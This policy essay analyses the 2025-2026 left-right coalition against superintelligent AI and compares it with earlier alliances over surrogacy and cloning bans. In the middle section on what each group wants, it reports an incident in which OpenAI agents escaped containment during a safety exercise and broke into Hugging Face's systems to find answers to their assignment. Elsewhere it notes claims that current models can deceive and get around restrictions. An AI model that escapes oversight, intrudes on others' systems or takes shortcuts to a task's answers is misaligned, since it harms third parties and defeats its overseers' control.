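The ratings of opposition and of the link to abortion are judgements, and another reader might change some of them. But the strength of the opposition explains the American outcomes about as well as the form of cooperation does. Bans passed easily in New York in 1992 and California in 2006, when opponents were weak. Campaigners faced strong opponents when they failed to pass the cloning ban and when they eventually lost the surrogacy bans in New York and Michigan. Italy's government also faced strong opposition, but it passed its law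 with a parliamentary majority and did not need the feminists' support.

In the table, bans strongly linked to abortion also tended to fail or be repealed, but the link was strongest in the contests over cloning and in Michigan, where opponents were well organised. Ten campaigns are too few to separate the effect of the abortion link from that of organised opposition. The campaigns are also not independent, since New York appears twice with the same law and Jennifer Lahl worked on several of them.

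The cases are also unusual because journalists and scholars tend to write about alliances that surprise them, so it is impossible to estimate from the table how often such an alliance succeeds. A single case can still refute a general rule. Nebraska shows that a state can restrict surrogacy without a visible alliance, and New York in 2020 shows that an alliance with prominent feminists can lose. To find out how much an alliance usually helps, a researcher would also need to include the forgotten bills, starting with the seventy that legislators introduced in 1987, and record who supported each one before checking its outcome.

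## The left-right coalition against superintelligent AI

By December 2026 the coalition against superintelligence had two joint statements and a bill in Congress, but no law. Its signers range from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to labour unions and progressive Democrats. They agree that companies should not build superintelligence now, but have not agreed on a law to stop it. News reports on the bill name no Republican sponsor.

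### Blocking federal pre-emption in 2025

The left and right first won together on a narrower issue, states' power to enforce their own AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of those laws for ten years. Technology companies disliked having to follow different rules in each state. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied a version of the clause to federal broadband money.

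The clause's opponents had different reasons for opposing it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Seventeen Republican governors defended the states' right to legislate, Bannon attacked the technology companies, and Democrats wanted to keep state rules on discrimination and consumer protection. Blackburn briefly accepted a five-year version, then abandoned it and moved to delete the clause. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it.

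The vote overstates how much the 99 senators agreed. Cruz voted to delete the clause once he had lost, and none of them had to decide what an AI law should contain. Supporters of pre-emption also failed to get it into the annual defence bill later that year, but the victory was incomplete, because in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Two statements and a bill

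The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The institute's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that could outperform "all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signers want a prohibition on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition is a moratorium, since it would end once both conditions were met, but the statement does not name anyone to decide when they have been.

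In January 2026 the institute held a three-day meeting in New Orleans, which led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34 principles under five themes: keeping people in control of AI, preventing any company or institution from gaining too much power from it, human experience such as childhood and family life, personal liberty, and holding companies legally accountable. One principle repeats the 2025 demand on superintelligence. Others concern off-switches, children, legal personhood for AI and companies' liability for harm. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, presented the declaration as support for a better kind of AI, which he said could "help humanity flourish like never before".

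Senator Bernie Sanders, who had voted for the broad cloning ban in 2001, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026, with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes two definitions of the AI that the bill would permanently ban. One covers AI that outperforms people at most tasks or in most fields of mental work. The other covers AI that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

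The bill would also immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a model poses a systemic risk. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

The bill's third prohibition covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the ability to deceive people, modify the system's own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

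| | Statement on Superintelligence | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
| Form | One-sentence demand | 34 principles | Federal bill |
| Superintelligence | Prohibited until both conditions are met | The same | Prohibited permanently |
| Less advanced AI | Not covered | General principles on safety, children, liability and power | Pause above 10^25 operations, and a ban on systems with a precursor trait |
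| Who would decide | Not specified | Not specified | A new cabinet department |
| Penalties | None | Calls for company liability | Up to 20 years in prison, and closure of offending companies |

The sponsors' first definition was even wider than the one Stan reports. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. That would cover AI as capable as people, which is far short of AI that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. The summary also didn't specify whether "human" meant an average person or the best expert in each field.

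### Who supports which text

The 2025 statement has more than 134,000 signatures. Its first signers, according to the Future of Life Institute, include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed the declaration. Bengio, Bannon and Rice signed both, so the two lists partly reflect the same alliance.

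Support for the bill is narrower. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports endorsements from several employees of AI companies, mentions no Republican supporter and considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, treats it as a project of the Democratic Party's left. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in early January 2027.

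The best opportunity to bring conservative signers behind the bill came on September 15 at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Future of Life Institute conference in Washington. By then Sanders had announced the bill but not introduced it. He told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie", and Bannon spoke after him. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that the speakers mostly agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what they should be. Bannon asked for tougher restrictions, but Curi does not report that he endorsed Sanders's bill.

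Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, gave a clearer response. He said the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but asked for "a more measured approach". He is the kind of conservative the sponsors most need, since he already accepts their account of the danger.

The coalition depends heavily on the Future of Life Institute, which published both statements, ran the Assembly and is paying for a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. This makes the coalition easier for critics on the right to attack. Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'* calls Humans First, a group active in Florida, an "AI doomer-funded outfit" that only pretends to be right-wing. Even if that is true of Humans First, it does not explain the involvement of Bannon, who has his own audience, or of Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who in March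 2026 told state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from harmful AI companions.

### What each group wants

AI-safety researchers make the coalition's only argument that is mainly about superintelligence. They fear that people will lose control of a system more capable than they are. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, said that on the present course the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity." Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly, and that nobody should take the gamble.

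Progressives share the fear of losing control but also object to who holds the power. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the future cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". The sponsors cite an incident in which, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. The agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

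Casar also makes an economic argument, calling for Democrats to become "AI populists" and stand with workers who expect AI to enrich billionaires at their expense (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). In June Sanders proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to create a public wealth fund. That proposal is in some tension with the ban, because the fund would be worth more if the companies built more powerful systems.

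The populist right also attacks the companies' power. Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", and he and Sanders both oppose new data centres. In Britain, where the campaign group ControlAI is seeking a similar ban, an argument about sovereignty may appeal to the right. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a supporter who told colleagues that "we need to take back control", echoing the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

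Religious members worry about what AI might replace in people's lives. The declaration's preamble objects to machines as counsellors, caregivers and companions, and warns of damage to "childhood and family, faith, and community". Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the 2025 statement. In an open letter to Trump in May 2025, the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez supported AI tools that cure diseases but opposed autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control.

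The unions that signed the declaration are concerned about jobs. An employer does not need superintelligence to replace a call-centre worker or a translator, so a ban on superintelligence alone would do little for many of their members. It would also do little for parents who worry about companion chatbots. The AI-safety groups could not accept a law on liability or child safety that left out superintelligence, but the unions and parents might, because they get more from the declaration's other principles.

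### Whether the bill would ban today's AI

The sharpest criticism of the bill is that it would outlaw AI that people already use. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, bases this criticism on the bill's list of six precursor traits. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including for a company's internal use. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models could do both.

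Companies might argue over how much acceleration counts as "greatly". In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. But Reason points out that the word "automate" has no such qualification. It also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

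Casar has answered publicly that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he has said he is excited about the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. The bill would not pause most AI, but Reason's complaint is about the most advanced models. The sponsors give a better reply in their press releases, where they say they mean to restrict those models. They argue that companies have already lost control of them, and that Meta and OpenAI had promised to stop development if their technology became too dangerous. Under the bill, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after changing it.

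Some of the traits could be very difficult to remove. A model that writes software well is also useful for AI research, so a company probably couldn't remove the research ability without losing much of the software ability. Deception is also hard to remove, because a model that can write a convincing liar in a novel has at least some ability to deceive. A narrower definition of deception could exclude fiction, but it would be harder to define AI research ability in a way that excludes ordinary programming.

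Reason is therefore right about how far the bill reaches. Whether this is a fault depends on how dangerous one thinks the current models are. The bill is difficult for the coalition because signers of the 2025 statement agreed to stop a future system, and supporting the bill would mean backing restrictions on present ones.

### A ban or ordinary regulation

Many of the bill's critics also want the government to do something about AI. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would have the Energy Department set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a year later Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. People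 who think testing can make advanced AI safe enough would prefer this approach. A test is of little use to those who think nobody knows how to control superintelligence, unless the government can stop a system that fails.

Opponents of both kinds of law emphasise what people would lose. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called the proposed ban "a profound mistake" (ITIF 2026). He said more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Casar's remark about medicine suggests that the sponsors see some merit in this objection. They could answer that a specialised drug-discovery system need not outperform people at most tasks, though it might still exceed the limit of 10^25 operations.

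The proposed department also divides the coalition. The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026) calls the AI industry "a convenient excuse" for Sanders to demand more government control. Dossier makes a related complaint about his earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt data centre construction until Congress passed AI safeguards. One condition for lifting the moratorium is federal approval of AI products before release, a power Dossier fears the government would use for political censorship.

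A conservative can object to this without defending the technology companies. Many Republicans opposed pre-emption in 2025 because they did not want Washington to take AI policy away from the states, and a federal department that licenses every advanced model would concentrate that power in Washington. But states can hardly enforce a ban on superintelligence by themselves, because a company could move its work elsewhere. Republicans who support the ban would therefore have to accept some federal enforcement.

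In a podcast interview released on November 11, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and said it might attract Republicans. Such a bill could leave out the new department and the general pause. It would still need a workable definition of recursive self-improvement, which the present bill lacks. AI already helps engineers write code for the next models, so the law would have to specify how much of the work people must still do.

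### China and loyalty to Trump

Sanders and Bannon disagree most openly about China. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, and compares this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear talks with the Soviet Union. At the Assembly, Bannon demanded that the United States first "quarantine" its AI from the Chinese Communist Party, with "no chips, no black marketed chips". The division doesn't fall strictly between left and right, since Steinhauser had also called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi.

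The two men's demands overlap a little. The sponsors' summary lists export controls as one way to stop other countries from building superintelligence, and Bannon could support those. Sanders could also threaten to cut off chips as leverage in negotiations. But a treaty would need inspections and regular contact between the two governments, which would be hard to combine with the complete separation Bannon wants.

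China also affects when members would accept a pause at home. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause unless other countries agree to one. The bill would start the pause at once and pursue agreements afterwards. If Chinese companies continued, the pause would burden Americans and might still leave them in danger. The sponsors' case is stronger if American companies are the most likely to build superintelligence first, because then even an American pause alone would gain time for negotiations.

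Republicans in Congress also have to consider the president's position on AI. In September Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026) contrasts his wish to speed up AI development with calls from the heads of AI companies to slow it down. At the Assembly, Sanders called Trump's "ignorance" of AI "truly embarrassing". Bannon can share a stage with a critic of the president because Bannon holds no office, but a Republican senator who sponsored Sanders's bill would risk Trump's opposition in the next primary.

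The 2025 pre-emption vote shows that Republican senators will sometimes break with the White House over AI. But they did so together and could still vote for the rest of Trump's bill, whereas a vote for the superintelligence ban would reject his main aim for the technology.

### What polls show

Polls find wide support for caution, but their wording often combines positions that divide the coalition. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI more capable than people. Sixty-four percent said either nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. The 64 percent figure supports the 2025 statement but is weaker evidence for Sanders's permanent ban, because it includes people who would allow superintelligence once it is proven safe.

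The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters in February and asked them to choose between opposing statements. More than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm. The institute describes the choice as between a "pro-human" future and a race to replace people. Few respondents are likely to choose replacement when a poll presents it that way. A question that mentioned lost medical advances or Chinese competition might get a different answer.

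Independent polls suggest that Republicans and Democrats are fairly close on AI in general. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The other options were more excited than concerned, or equally both. In a Gallup poll that spring, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans said they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, than develop AI quickly with fewer rules.

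Both polls came before the bill, and neither asked about superintelligence. The Gallup result is better evidence for ordinary regulation than for a ban. Democrats and Republicans may also be coming to worry about different aspects of AI. In a 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier, and Democrats accounted for much of the increase. To find out whether Republican voters would accept Sanders's bill, a pollster would have to describe its permanent ban, new department and prison terms, and ask whether they would still support it if China did not stop.

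## Testing the AI coalition against the earlier ones

Anyone who argues from the earlier bans that the AI coalition will last, or that it will split, relies on three premises:

1. We can identify why the earlier alliances lost members or votes.
2. The same causes are at work in the AI coalition, or are missing from it.
3. They would have the same effect on AI as they had on surrogacy, cloning and egg sales.

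We know what strained the earlier alliances but not how much each strain mattered, because well-organised opponents and disputes over abortion usually appeared together. We can also count supporters more easily than we can learn why they left. Sixty-three Democrats voted for the broad cloning ban in 2001. Bart Stupak, a Democrat, proposed a similar ban in 2009, and The New Atlantis' *Part Four* counts sixty Republican cosponsors but only two Democratic ones. Cosponsoring a bill takes more commitment than voting for it, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but little of the alliance seems to have remained in the House.

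Few people foresaw this. In August 2001 Fox News quoted Adam Wolfson, a conservative editor, on "an emerging coalition" against biotechnology that could change American politics. Virginia Postrel, who opposed the coalition, agreed with him. Both were well informed, but they were wrong. People now say similar things about AI. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute jokes about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). In an interview for *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026), Joe Allen, who works on Steve Bannon's podcast, imagined Bernie Sanders teaming up with Marsha Blackburn or Ron DeSantis.

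### The same fears but different laws

Religious conservatives and feminists supported one surrogacy bill for different reasons. Many members of the AI coalition share the same fears but disagree about what to do. A conservative who had fought Sanders over health care and climate policy described this as "different policies, same fears" in The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Bannon praised Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly in September for "a great job of summarizing the risk". But Bannon expects legislation to be slow and complicated, so he wants President Trump to take executive action, while Sanders wants Congress to act. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) calls their proposals "far apart".

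The shared fear of catastrophe makes some of the earlier quarrels less likely. A socialist and a Catholic may disagree about what degrades a woman, but neither wants humanity to die out, so they have less need to keep quiet about their reasons.

On the other hand, the fear rests on a prediction that new evidence could change. If researchers found a convincing way to control superintelligence, many safety researchers would no longer want a ban, but some religious members still would. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI tells Woolf that evangelicals believe God gave people a special place and that "we are not to be superseded by anything else". Allen calls the attempt to build something greater than the human mind blasphemous. Their view resembles the corruption objection because even safe superintelligence would supersede people.

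Partial agreements should be easier to reach on AI than on cloning. Dave Weldon's allies could not vote for a law that forbade implanting a cloned embryo, the only act that might save it. A weak AI law would stop less than Sanders wants, but it would not normally require anyone to do something he thinks is wrong. The exception would be a law that licensed superintelligence once it passed certain tests. People who want a permanent ban might reject such a law as an endorsement of superintelligence.

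The table sets out what would have to happen in AI to match each earlier strain.

| Strain | Earlier example | What would count as the same in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Congress could not agree on research cloning | Members agree to stop superintelligence but block each other's bills over what else to stop |
| Lost benefits | Patients' groups defended research cloning | Patients or workers turn against a ban that would cost them treatments or income |
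| Industry | Agencies and clinics lobbied for legal surrogacy | Companies defeat the coalition's politicians or win over its moderates |
| A deeper dispute | Abortion | Arguing for the ban helps a member's opponents on something that matters more |
| Borrowed names | Anti-abortion groups advertised the left's support | One member claims another's support for a text the other has not endorsed |
| Technical change | Gestational surrogacy | A new method answers one member's objection but not the others' |

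### Scope and benefits

The coalition has already divided over scope. Its 2025 statement covers only superintelligence, while Sanders's bill would also restrict present models. In the cloning debate, First Things' *The Time Has Come to Outlaw Human Cloning* warned of "phony bans" and said the trouble would lie in how a law defined cloning. The meaning of "superintelligence" is even easier to stretch. Roll Call reports that Trump now uses the word for AI in general, because "artificial" makes it "sound fake". If others follow him, voters may think a ban on superintelligence would ban all AI.

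Canada outlawed human reproductive cloning when no one had done it, which counters the objection in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist." The difficulty is recognising the banned thing in time. A doctor knows when she is transferring a cloned embryo, but a company might finish a superintelligent system before anyone agreed that it was one. The list of precursor traits in Sanders's bill is meant to solve this problem, and it is why the bill is so broad.

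Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has proposed a clearer division. In *Chapter 8*, Aguirre (2025) would prohibit a runaway advance to superintelligence, with definitions "as crisp as possible", and leave existing powerful general systems to regulators. Coalition members could then support the prohibition together and argue separately about a Department of Artificial Intelligence, though they would still have to decide where the prohibition starts.

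A ban on AI development also threatens larger benefits than a cloning ban did. In 2002 cures from research cloning were only a hope, whereas people already use AI at work and in medicine. Advocates of a halt have responded by proposing exemptions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would allow narrow AI for problems in biology and medicine during a moratorium, and permit more uses as scientists understood the systems better. *The Closing Window* (2026) would let people keep running existing models, which it describes as not catastrophically dangerous, but would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, argues that people can get nearly all the benefits they want from AI without going significantly beyond the best systems of 2023.

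These exemptions resemble the one Canada made for embryos left over from IVF. But ban advocates wrote them, so they aren't evidence that patients or companies would accept such terms. The exemptions also could not preserve the savings that employers hope to make by replacing staff with general-purpose AI. This may hurt the coalition less than it seems, because the unions that signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration see those savings as lost jobs.

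### Money and attention

Woolf reports that in August 2025 Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others pledged $200 million to two super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Election spending differs from lobbying, but the sum is more than a hundred times what the biotechnology industry's trade association spent on lobbying around the first cloning bills. The pledge came eight weeks after the Senate voted to protect state AI laws, so the coalition's victory in that vote doesn't show that it can win against this much spending.

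The November 2026 election results offer the AI coalition some encouragement. *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of the AI-critical podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, said that voters had widely rejected "AI boosters" and new data centres. But voters who dislike a data centre may have no view on superintelligence.

Companies could also weaken the coalition by offering part of what it wants. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to rein in development of its most advanced systems and asked for laws on transparency and outside audits. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Shepard and Birnbaum quote Sanders's response that this was "a start, but it's not enough". Steinhauser, who did not endorse Sanders's bill, might be satisfied with less. If AI companies lobby seriously for audits, the coalition could lose its moderates even if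 it is never defeated in a vote.

Its local supporters may lose interest too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that dozens of cities and counties and about a dozen states, under both Democrats and Republicans, were considering pauses on data centres. But Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* warns that people who stop a project near their homes may not stay involved in wider questions about AI. Many feminists similarly left the surrogacy debate once their anger about the Baby M trial had passed.

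### Whether anything could take abortion's place

Abortion damaged these alliances more than an ordinary disagreement would have, because some feminist arguments for the bans, such as the argument about regret, also helped opponents of abortion.

The AI coalition's most visible dispute is over China, but it does not work in this way, because a conservative who calls superintelligence dangerous does not strengthen the case for trusting China. When Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked him for "inviting foreign nationals" to advise on American AI rules, Responsible Statecraft reports. Steinhauser told Axios that week that the Chinese Communist Party was "our adversary". The dispute is more likely to block a law than to make members regret having signed a statement. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, has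 already rejected a moratorium, saying "we will lose the race."

The AI coalition matches the earlier ones more closely on the question of federal power. A conservative who argues that companies cannot be trusted with advanced AI helps Sanders make the case for a new department to license it.

On the left, the dispute most like the one over abortion is whether superintelligence is a real danger or industry hype. Brian Merchant, who writes about AI and labour, told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left". The podcast's description of the November elections refers to AI-safety "grifters". People who think warnings of extinction advertise the companies' products have good reason to fear that joining a campaign against superintelligence would help those companies. Although the escape of OpenAI's agents in July doesn't prove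 that superintelligence would be fatal, it makes this view harder to hold, since no company would choose to advertise such an escape.

Neither dispute has decades of court rulings behind it, or organisations as large as those that fight over abortion. The coalition is better off without an exact counterpart to abortion, but AI itself could become a partisan issue. Wu reports that progressives want Democratic presidential candidates to take up the superintelligence ban. If the party added the ban to its platform, a Republican who had signed the 2025 statement would have to explain why he agreed with the Democrats.

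### Borrowed names

Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes AI could destroy humanity, was uncomfortable with his allies at a British protest in February 2026. The safety group Pause AI had organised it with Pull the Plug, which leans left. According to Understanding AI, Hazelden later told readers that the mood was "generic lefty anti-big-tech", which he did not want to "lend weight to". He was only one protester, but his complaint shows that safety advocates can feel as awkward alongside the left as Michael Walzer felt alongside Senator Brownback in 2002.

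Tegmark's joke is the closest parallel so far to what the National Right to Life Committee did in 2002, because it presents Bannon and Sanders as partners although they have not endorsed the same law. An advertisement that presented Bannon as a supporter of Sanders's bill would be a closer match. Bannon seems not to mind being paired with Sanders, and told the Assembly that the two of them were trying to "raise up above partisanship".

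Vague demands increase the risk of such misunderstandings. About 200 people joined a San Francisco protest in March, compared with about 25 at earlier American protests over AI safety. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, asked the companies to pause only if their competitors paused too, and left out most of the details. That was sensible for a march, but it could cause problems when supporters learn the details later, as happened with Rifkin's signers.

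### Technical change

Gestational surrogacy weakened the case for a ban, and the AI coalition could face a similar problem if methods for controlling AI improved. Technical change could also make a ban harder to enforce without resolving anyone's objections to the technology. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* describes how laws written for one cloning technique fail to cover new ones. The computing limit in Sanders's bill has the same weakness. The limit is 10^25 operations, roughly what Aguirre estimated OpenAI used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model. With better algorithms, a company could train a more dangerous system and stay below the limit.

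Some advocates would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues for this but concedes that if people could ever train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, the measures needed to stop them would become "onerous, and would fail more quickly". Conservatives who already distrust a federal AI department would probably find such measures hard to accept. By contrast, patients would have lost less from a ban on research cloning once scientists could make similar stem cells from adult skin.

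Time may also affect the two causes differently. Opponents of surrogacy lost ground partly because the harms they had predicted seldom occurred. A year without an AI catastrophe may also reassure the public, but it is poor evidence about the safety of systems nobody has built yet, and smaller accidents could alarm people again.

### Cloning as a precedent in the AI debate

Writers on AI have used cloning mainly to show that societies can refuse a technology, which is different from showing that left-right coalitions last. Aguirre's 2023 essay lists human cloning and germ-line engineering, which changes genes that children inherit, among technologies that humanity chose not to develop or stopped advancing. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecasting paper, cites restraint on cloning since the 1990s as one reason to think people might slow AI.

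Karpf gives the fullest account in *The myth of technological inevitability*. He went through back issues of the technology magazine Wired and found that it regularly described human cloning as inevitable between 1997 and 2002. The magazine predicted on a February 2001 cover that someone would clone a human within twelve months. Michael Bishop, whose company claimed rights to part of the procedure, thought someone probably already had, because it was "too bloody easy". Karpf thinks people who call a technology inevitable are avoiding the question of whether anyone should want it, and he suspects AI companies of doing the same.

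He is right that such predictions can be wrong, but his explanation of why cloning stalled fits AI badly. Cloning scientists needed public money, laboratories and colleagues to check their work, and producing Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts. A rogue university team would also have had to deceive its own ethics board. AI companies have private money and their own laboratories, and they can sell each improvement as they make it. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* says that cloning children was "not part of any respectable research agenda", whereas superintelligence is on the agenda of some of the world's most valuable companies.

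A critic of the comparison argues in the discussion of *Efficacy of AI activism* that campaigners against earlier technologies never faced corporations able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or politicians who thought the technology vital to national competitiveness. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds little history to learn from, since few if any earlier technologies could have increased economic output tenfold.

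The research group AI Impacts has looked for precedents where the incentives were stronger. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws on nuclear power, geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that regulators find it much easier to prevent an invention than to stop an existing one from spreading. This favours banning superintelligence before anyone builds it, but is little help with the models that Sanders's bill would restrict.

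Other advocates prefer military precedents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret by default. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites bans on chemical weapons. These precedents fit the military stakes better than cloning does. But the American government already controlled the bomb in 1946, whereas private companies control the most advanced AI.

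None of these precedents shows that a ban needs a left-right coalition. The alliance against cloning failed to pass an American law, yet nobody is known to have cloned a child.

### Signs to watch

A bill with sponsors from both parties would be the best evidence that the coalition is holding, because sponsors have to defend every clause. The obvious candidate for 2027 is Greg Casar's proposed "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. A Republican sponsor would mean more if the bill also defined recursive self-improvement. Josh Hawley's 2025 bill to evaluate advanced AI, with fines of at least $1 million a day, shows that joint sponsorship is possible, but Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists cosponsors from only Connecticut and Tennessee. Two rival superintelligence bills, one from each party, would be a bad sign, as rival bills were in the cloning debate.

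It would also help if unions, churches and safety groups agreed on and published a list of the AI that should stay lawful. They could test the list on a difficult case, such as a hospital that wants to train a drug-discovery system above the bill's computing limit. If they could not agree on that case, they would be unlikely to agree when companies asked Congress for exemptions.

Elections will show how much the members value one another. In March 2026, a super PAC led by the AI-safety advocate Brad Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee in a North Carolina primary against a challenger whom Sanders had endorsed, and Foushee narrowly won. Groups can disagree about candidates and still work together on a law, but if the safety groups often opposed candidates Sanders endorsed, his allies would have less reason to trust them.

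What politicians do when they are close to power is harder to fake than a signature. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Axios asked nearly twenty possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call to stop building machines that people cannot control. Only one answered directly. On the right, Marsha Blackburn led the bipartisan effort to protect state AI laws in 2025, then proposed a single federal rulebook. She told Mitchell that Trump had asked her to introduce it. Her proposal includes protections for children and artists, so she has not simply joined the companies' side. But her shift suggests that a member of Congress with access to the president may prefer a deal within her own party.

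If Trump took the executive action Bannon wants, the left would have no vote on the text, and Sanders would have to decide whether to support a restriction he had not helped to write. The next president could also revoke the action.
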